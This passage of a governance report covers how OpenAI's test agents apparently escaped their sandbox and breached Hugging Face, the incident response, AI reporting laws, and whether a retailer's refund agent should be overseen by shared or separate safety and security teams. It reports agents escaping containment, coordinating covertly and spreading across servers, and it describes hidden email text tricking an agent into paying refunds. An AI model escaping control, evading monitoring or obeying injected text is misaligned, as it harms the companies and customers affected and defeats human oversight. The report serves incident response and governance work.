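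Over the next few days, OpenAI extended the shutdown from the test to the models. By July 23, it had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family and had locked the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down another, little-used version from the same family. It moved the affected versions to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

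Locking the weights prevents an employee from accidentally starting the same model in another project, where the fixes to the hacking test would not apply. Unlike deletion, it also keeps the model available as evidence. The version that OpenAI found on July 29 shows why a developer needs a complete list of its model copies before an incident.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI has connected the monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions to an alert system, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

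This rule reverses the default from June 27, when staff investigated an alert and let the hacking test continue. The suspicious activity was real, so if the alert had been severe enough to page someone, the new rule would have called for a pause. Staff no longer have to prove the activity is dangerous before stopping it.

However, the 30-minute notification is a goal, and the two periods together could last an hour. A response within an hour would probably have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to spread beyond the first worker to several groups of servers. For the retailer, an hour could mean another $17,500 in bad refunds. OpenAI is developing systems to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page and to halt all tests of a given type across the company.

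OpenAI also plans to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its safety incident plan. The protocol will specify which behaviours require escalation and who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties or restart. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI didn't name the people or roles that would make these decisions.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work and lawyers are consulted. The retailer could let anyone on shift stop the refunds but require a more senior person to approve a restart, because a mistaken restart could repeat the whole incident, which is worse than delaying some refunds.

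### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face couldn't switch off the agents attacking it or read their reasoning. It could only detect the intrusion, remove the agents and replace what they had stolen. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its tests. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions by the agents.

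The breached organization published its account three days after the intrusion ended, while still unsure whether the intruder had taken customer or partner data. Publishing then, rather than waiting for a complete explanation, helped OpenAI connect the breach to its own agents sooner.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations give outsiders a way to report attacks coming from their systems. If Hugging Face had used such a channel to report the OpenAI server it had found, the two companies might have connected their findings before July 20.

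### Who has to report, and when

No single law covers all harm by AI agents. The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining or having reason to believe that one occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | From January 1, 2027 |
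| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident, such as a death or serious property damage | Generally 15 days; less for deaths and critical infrastructure | Depends on the system, as the Act takes effect in stages |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed the safety chapter and provide the most capable models | Serious incident involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, but signing is voluntary |
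| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it | Yes |
| US state breach laws | Organisations that hold residents' data | Unauthorised access to certain personal data | Varies by state | Yes |

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice adds detail to this duty. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that financial firms and operators of essential services in the EU may have further duties under two other laws, DORA and NIS2. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

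*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that, under the state's law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report harm on that scale and some smaller incidents that kill or injure someone. According to Mission Local, they must also report dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation, even if nobody is hurt. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. At a hearing on August 10, a state official said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

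New York's similar definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability rather than deception, so the exclusion might not apply to a similar breach in 2027 if agents hid their actions from OpenAI. The state would still have to find that the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

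Under California's law, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts it either then or when the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company can't gain time by postponing a formal decision.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports made to the state from public records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack, but the state must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer to do so.

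The rules may become stricter. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### One event under several laws, or none

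The burst of wrong refunds probably triggers none of the duties in the table, whether the cause was the update or the fraudster. The retailer doesn't develop frontier models, a refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, and nobody's personal data has leaked. The retailer's contracts with its insurer or the payment company might still require a report.

If the agent also emailed customers' addresses to strangers, the GDPR could apply to a retailer with European customers. The GDPR's definition of a breach covers both accidental and unlawful disclosure, so the retailer has 72 hours to report either way and may have to do so before it knows the cause. Many US state laws cover narrower categories of data, such as Social Security numbers or financial account details, so the same leak might not trigger them.

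In the Hugging Face breach, the developer and the victim had separate reporting duties. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, but breach laws might have required Hugging Face to notify people if the intruder took their personal data. The EU code's five-day deadline might also have applied to OpenAI because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available, but that would depend on whether the code covers a version running internally with its safeguards off.

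A worse incident could trigger several reporting duties at once. Suppose an agent running on a frontier model breaks into a European hospital's computer systems, exposes patient records and shuts down equipment, and a patient dies. The model's developer might have two days to report the incident under the EU code and 15 days under SB 53, with the SB 53 deadline falling to 24 hours if other patients were in imminent danger. The hospital would have 72 hours to report the exposed records under the GDPR, and might also have to give an early warning within 24 hours under NIS2.

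## Shared or separate governance

Governing an AI agent means deciding who accepts its risks, who sets its permissions, who pays for controls, who can stop it and who is responsible for the harm it does. At the retailer, someone has to accept $400 a day in mistaken refunds, and someone has to choose the $100 limit and pay for the monitor. If nobody decides these things beforehand, staff have to decide them during an incident, while the agent is still paying out money.

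The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to state in policy who owns an agent's risks and who is legally accountable for the agent. They want an agent's designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need human approval. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can pay out $1 million a day and look up customers' addresses arguably goes beyond such tasks, so someone senior at the retailer should have to accept the risk in writing.

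The retailer could organise these decisions in three ways:

- One function: a single head of AI risk has the staff and budget for both errors and attacks.
- Two functions: a safety team deals with errors and misaligned behaviour, and a security team deals with attacks. Each has its own budget, list of agents, logs and response plan.
- Two expert teams with shared records: each team keeps its own specialists and tests, but both use one inventory of agents, one set of telemetry and one triage desk, which receives every alert and decides what to do first. One executive settles disagreements.

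The retailer may have a security manager but nobody with "safety" in their job title. Fraud then goes to the security manager and mistakes go to Dana, the support manager, so the retailer has two functions without having decided to separate them.

Engineers face a similar choice when they design products that must be both safe and secure. They can extend their safety methods to cover malicious causes (a unified approach) or keep separate methods for safety and security and coordinate them (an integrated approach). According to *A unified versus integrated approach*, from the technical publisher Packt, working without coordination is clearly inefficient and leads to a lot of rework, but the choice between the unified and integrated approaches is less obvious.

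### Reasons to share

Refund limits, good records and a way to stop every copy of the agent protect against both errors and attacks. Two departments that work separately may build these controls twice, or each may assume the other has built them.

Engineers have also developed ways to analyse both risks together. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, proposes one definition that covers both, and argues for joint methods based on systems theory, which studies how the parts of a system interact. One such method, STPA-Sec, leaves the question of intent until last. For the refund agent, it might go like this:

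1. List the losses the retailer can't accept, such as paying money that nobody is owed or sending a customer's address to a stranger.
2. Draw a diagram of what controls what, and what information comes back. The returns policy guides the agent, the agent instructs the payment system, and the warehouse reports which items have arrived.
3. Ask how each action could cause a loss. The agent could issue a refund that nobody is owed, fail to issue one that somebody is owed, pay before the coat comes back, or keep refunding a recalled product after the recall has ended.
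4. Look for causes, both accidental and deliberate. The agent might pay too early because a warehouse scanner malfunctioned or because a fraudster altered the warehouse's records.

In the fourth step, the agent wrongly believes that the coat has arrived, whatever the cause. Checking the courier's delivery record as well would catch many such cases. Supporters of the method argue that an organisation can change its own design but can't control who attacks it, and may never learn whether a loss was deliberate. The retailer would still need a security specialist, because someone who knows little about fraud might list only the broken scanner.

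Shared governance also helps when nobody knows whether an incident is a safety or a security problem. In the burst of wrong refunds described earlier, every half-hour two teams spent arguing over who should handle it could cost the retailer another $8,750. A joint triage desk could stop the agent first and look for the cause afterwards. However, two separate teams could do almost as well if each had the authority to stop the agent without asking the other.

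After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour can take new forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It added that recognising such behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of model training. This is good evidence that responders need several kinds of expertise, but weaker evidence for merging departments. In late June, the leaders of incident response did not learn what on-call responders knew about the agents' message board, and that can happen in a merged department too. A shared triage desk might have helped more, because someone with the internal team's report from May could have seen in June that the problem was a month old.

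Safety rules can miss security risks, as the regulation of medical devices shows. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but Qi and colleagues recount that it still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and that Congress passed a law requiring this in 2022. They conclude that risk management should cover both safety and security explicitly. The example also counts against merging the two carelessly, because a department responsible for "safety" in general can overlook attackers for years.

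Lin and colleagues propose a single risk framework, with monitoring and red teaming that cover both accidents and attacks. But they regard safety and security as distinct disciplines and recommend teams that combine engineers, security experts, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists. Their proposal is therefore closer to two expert teams that share records than to one department of generalists.

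### Reasons to separate

Accidents and attacks require different tests. Qi and colleagues describe the two kinds of work as different mathematical problems. Let L be the loss, c the choice of controls, x an ordinary email and a an attack:

- The safety team chooses c to minimise the average of L(c, x) over all ordinary emails.
- The security team chooses c to minimise the maximum of L(c, a) over all attacks.

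Suppose the retailer can afford only one of two controls, which cost the same. It could make the agent ask customers which item is damaged. This would cut the cost of ordinary errors from $400 to $200 a day, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster, who would answer the question. Or it could adopt the $5,000 daily cap described earlier, which would limit a $30,000 fraud but not reduce ordinary errors. The safety team would choose the question, and the security team would choose the cap.

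The question saves $73,000 a year and the cap saves $25,000 per attack, so the cap is worth more if such attacks happen at least three times a year. The safety team can measure the error rate, and the security team can best judge how often fraudsters will succeed, but someone with authority over both budgets has to compare the savings. Differences in expertise are therefore a good reason to have separate teams, but not to let each team decide its spending alone.

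The danger of a joint budget is that one concern takes most of the money. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation focused on strong defences may neglect cheap measures, such as the question about the damaged item, that would prevent accidents but that a determined attacker could bypass. An organisation focused on accidents may instead neglect defences against attackers. In the 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama 2 models, Qi and colleagues found 299 uses of the word "safety" and only five of "security", none of which dealt with attacks on AI. Word counts are crude evidence, and developers have since published many more tests of attacks on their models.

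The retailer could guarantee each team a minimum budget and let one executive allocate the rest. Two US research agencies have instead funded safety and security separately. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while a programme at the defence research agency DARPA funded research on defending AI against attack. Separate funding keeps either field from losing money to the other, but researchers who study a flaw that can lead to both accidents and attacks may have to present half of their work to each funder.

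Secrecy is another reason to keep the teams apart. Publishing the details of an accident helps other organisations avoid a similar one, but attackers benefit if an unfixed security flaw is made public. Qi and colleagues write that when the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, safety technology was often easier to share because information about security could expose weaknesses in American systems. Negotiators had to define the boundary between safety and security carefully, partly because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both.

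A company can still restrict particular records without splitting its whole system. OpenAI reported a flaw in its package service to the developer, JFrog, about two weeks before it told the public about the breach. The retailer could similarly let all staff see in the inventory that the agent can issue refunds, but show only a few people the exact wording that tricks it into paying. It would need to set these access rules carefully, because an attacker who broke into a fully open inventory would find a list of every agent's weaknesses.

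Separate functions can also check each other's work. If a single head of AI risk approves the agent's permissions and later investigates whether they caused an incident, she is judging her own decision. But separate safety and security teams aren't necessarily independent, since both may report to an executive who wants the agent to handle more emails. It matters more that the people who judge the agent's risks aren't the ones who benefit from it. Dana's department saves money whenever the agent answers a customer, so she shouldn't be the only person who can accept its risks. An auditor from outside her department could provide a check under any of the three arrangements.

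### What organisations do in practice

Government guidance on agents comes largely from security specialists. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations manage the security of AI within their existing cybersecurity frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. They also count misaligned behaviour as a security risk, so a company that followed their advice would make its security department responsible for some failures that involve no attacker.

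NIST has moved in a similar direction. Its 2023 AI risk framework treated safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It recommended drawing on fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and on NIST's cybersecurity framework for security. NIST's 2026 work on agents has concentrated on security and identity, although it also covers misaligned models.

The advantage of this approach is that security departments already control access, keep logs and have people on call at night. But they may know little about a company's ordinary work, so a security analyst who can quickly revoke the refund agent's credential might not notice that the agent has misunderstood the returns policy. The usual security tools can also miss harm to customers. Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA and Lakera argue that the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities is no longer enough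 to assess harm to an agent's users.

Other organisations govern the two together but keep some distinctions. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI has a joint chapter on safety and security, with separate commitments for safety measures and security measures. OpenAI's planned protocol for misaligned behaviour is part of its safety incident plan, but security signals can also trigger it. The triggers will include agents that coordinate without permission or get around another company's security controls. OpenAI plans to name the teams required for each response. Above these teams, an internal group of safety leaders from different departments advises management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees both safety and security. This roughly matches the arrangement with two expert teams, although OpenAI hasn't yet shown how well it works in an incident.

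*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a more centralised system, in which a central governance team keeps one register of safety and security risks for all of an organisation's agents. Developers fill in a form listing what their agent can do, which risks apply and which controls they have used, and the team checks it.

Each risk in the register needs a source, a way of failing and a harmful result. The source may be a component of the agent, the design of the system or a capability, such as running code or making payments. The failure may come from the agent itself, from outside manipulation or from a faulty tool. For the refund agent, one entry might be "pays a refund that nobody is owed". The source is its ability to make payments, and the failure could come from a misread email, hidden text or an order lookup that timed out. This one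 entry would therefore cover all three explanations of the refunded coat.

The register also shows that the labels matter little when one team handles all the risks. Khoo and colleagues sort harmful results into four security categories and five safety categories. They class an agent overwhelming a database with inefficient queries as a security risk, even though there is no attacker, and fraud as a safety hazard. They say the distinction is only meant to help find risks. If separate teams divided the work by these labels, a fraud could go to the safety team and an honest mistake to the security team.

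The central team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and requires controls only for risks that reach the organisation's thresholds. In one worked example, 38 risks apply to an imaginary research agent, but only ten reach the thresholds, and these require 17 controls. For an imaginary coding agent, 48 risks apply and 25 reach the thresholds, partly because its company has chosen a lower threshold. Whoever sets the thresholds accepts every risk below them, so that person should have the authority to accept losses.

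A single likelihood score fits accidents better than attacks. Khoo and colleagues give the coding agent's deletion of database tables a likelihood of 4, whether the agent makes a mistake or someone manipulates it. If hidden text almost never made the refund agent pay out, the retailer might score that risk at 1 and ignore it until a fraudster found wording that worked. The retailer could avoid this by scoring each entry twice, once for how often the failure happens in normal use and once for how easily an attacker could cause it. Khoo and colleagues do consider ease of attack when they score prompt injection, but they combine it with other factors in one score. They leave testing of the risks and controls to future work. The register is therefore a way to organise decisions, and there is no evidence yet that it reduces losses.

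### Dividing duties between companies

The retailer can assign duties to its own staff, but it can't make the model developer or the courier accept them without a contract. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its June 2026 brief that guidance should match what each party controls. The brief counts accidental harm from misaligned actions as part of agent security, although most of its advice concerns attacks. The examples in the last column apply the brief's division among parties to the refund agent.

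| Party | Role in the brief | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anticipate how people will use the model, assess general risks, help others add safeguards and improve defences against prompt injection | Train the model to treat a customer's email as a claim, not an order |
| Tool or harness provider | Supply components that others build into agents | Warn the retailer before changing a date format or a tool's description |
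| Deployer | Isolate the agent, limit its access, check inputs and outputs, monitor it and keep logs where appropriate | Set the $100 limit and keep the original emails |
| Third party that the agent deals with | Possibly detect how much authority an agent has | The payment company rejects a refund to an unfamiliar card |
| User | Choose what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant | Dana decides which mailboxes it can read |

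The brief assigns no specific duties to tool and harness providers. This is a serious omission because a faulty or malicious tool can mislead every agent that uses it. The retailer could use its contracts to require providers to give notice of changes, fix flaws by a deadline and keep the records needed to investigate an incident.

Giving users duties makes more sense for some agents than for others. The Frontier Model Forum wants users to understand that the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. That is reasonable when someone connects an assistant to their own mailbox. But the retailer's customers grant no permissions and may not know that an agent is reading their emails, so the retailer has to take on those duties itself.

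Legal responsibility may not follow the same division. Qi and colleagues describe a company that releases a model with no safeguards. If the model causes harm, the company could be liable in the United States. If the company had followed the best available practices and a user had deliberately bypassed them, a court might decide that the user, not the company, had caused the harm. Qi and colleagues call this area of law murky, partly because there is no settled standard for defending a model against attack. A fraudster's involvement wouldn't necessarily excuse the retailer. If hidden text in an email made the agent disclose a customer's address, the customer could argue that the retailer should never have let the agent look up that address for a stranger.

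### The White House accord

The US government has begun to ask the largest developers for a common structure of controls and oversight. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord also calls for internal monitoring and leaves room for later federal legislation.

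At many large companies, managers run the controls on financial risk, a separate internal team monitors them, outside auditors check both, and the board supervises. An AI developer could similarly have one team handle both safety and security, and keep oversight independent by having someone outside the team examine its work.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's new AI task force began work in October on a 120-day schedule and told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models. On December 3, the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to a Reuters story that also ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until January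 31, 2027, to agree on minimum standards for internal controls. Board reviews are also due in January, according to Stan's December 6 report, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies have agreed on the standards. Until then, they could learn how each company works but can't judge whether its controls are good enough. The standards will also have to make clear whether a "safety" auditor examines security. An auditor who checked only how models behave might approve a developer whose test agents could reach the internet through a badly protected service, while one who checked only the network might miss a model that ignores its limits whenever it finds a way around them. Both problems contributed to the Hugging Face breach, so the standards should cover both.

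The accord's main weakness is enforcement. It is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that missed the December deadline would break a public promise but no law. If the companies also choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but regulators can punish them for bad work. Publishing the auditors' findings, except for flaws that haven't been fixed, would help because outsiders could then compare the six companies.

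The accord doesn't cover businesses that only use agents, such as the retailer. It might still help the retailer if developers improve their models or share audit results with customers. But auditors of OpenAI or Anthropic won't check whether the retailer has given its refund agent too much access.

### Assigning the refund agent's decisions

None of this research compares losses or incident rates between organisations that combine safety and security and those that separate them. Such a comparison would be difficult. Large companies are more likely to have separate departments, but they also run more agents and attract more attackers, so counting incidents could make separation look worse than it is. A company with better shared telemetry would also discover more incidents. A fairer test would give several combined and separate teams the same simulated incidents, some accidental and some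 deliberate, and measure how long each team took to stop the agent and find the cause.

Until someone runs such tests, two expert teams with shared records look like the best choice for a company that can afford them. This arrangement keeps the different skills and tests and avoids most of the delay over ambiguous incidents. Its main drawback is coordination. If both teams have to approve every small change to the agent, Dana may wait weeks to correct an error in the returns policy while the agent keeps making mistakes. The retailer could require joint approval only for changes that widen the agent's access or raise its spending limits.

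A small retailer might do better with one team for both safety and security, even if that team is one person with a part-time security adviser. Separate teams make most sense where secrecy is essential, as in defence, and even there both teams should be able to stop an agent.

The table shows how the retailer might assign each decision. The executive in the last column is the retailer's chief operating officer. Under all three arrangements, the retailer as a company remains responsible to its customers, and an auditor from outside the chosen function should check the decisions.

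| Decision | One function | Two functions | Two expert teams with shared records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a risk | The head of AI risk accepts both the $400 a day in errors and the chance of a $30,000 fraud | The safety head accepts the errors and the security head accepts the fraud risk; nobody accepts the total | The chief operating officer accepts the total, with written advice from both teams |
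| Set permissions | The head of AI risk sets the agent's access and refund limits | Security sets access and safety sets refund limits | Dana proposes changes; both teams approve any that widen access or raise limits |
| Fund controls | The head of AI risk divides one budget | Each head spends a separate budget | Each team has a guaranteed minimum; the chief operating officer allocates the rest |
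| Halt the agent | Anyone on shift in the function | Anyone on shift in either function, without asking the other | Anyone on the triage desk or in either team |
| Answer for harm inside the company | The head of AI risk | The safety head for errors and the security head for attacks; disputed if the cause is unclear | The chief operating officer, whatever the cause |
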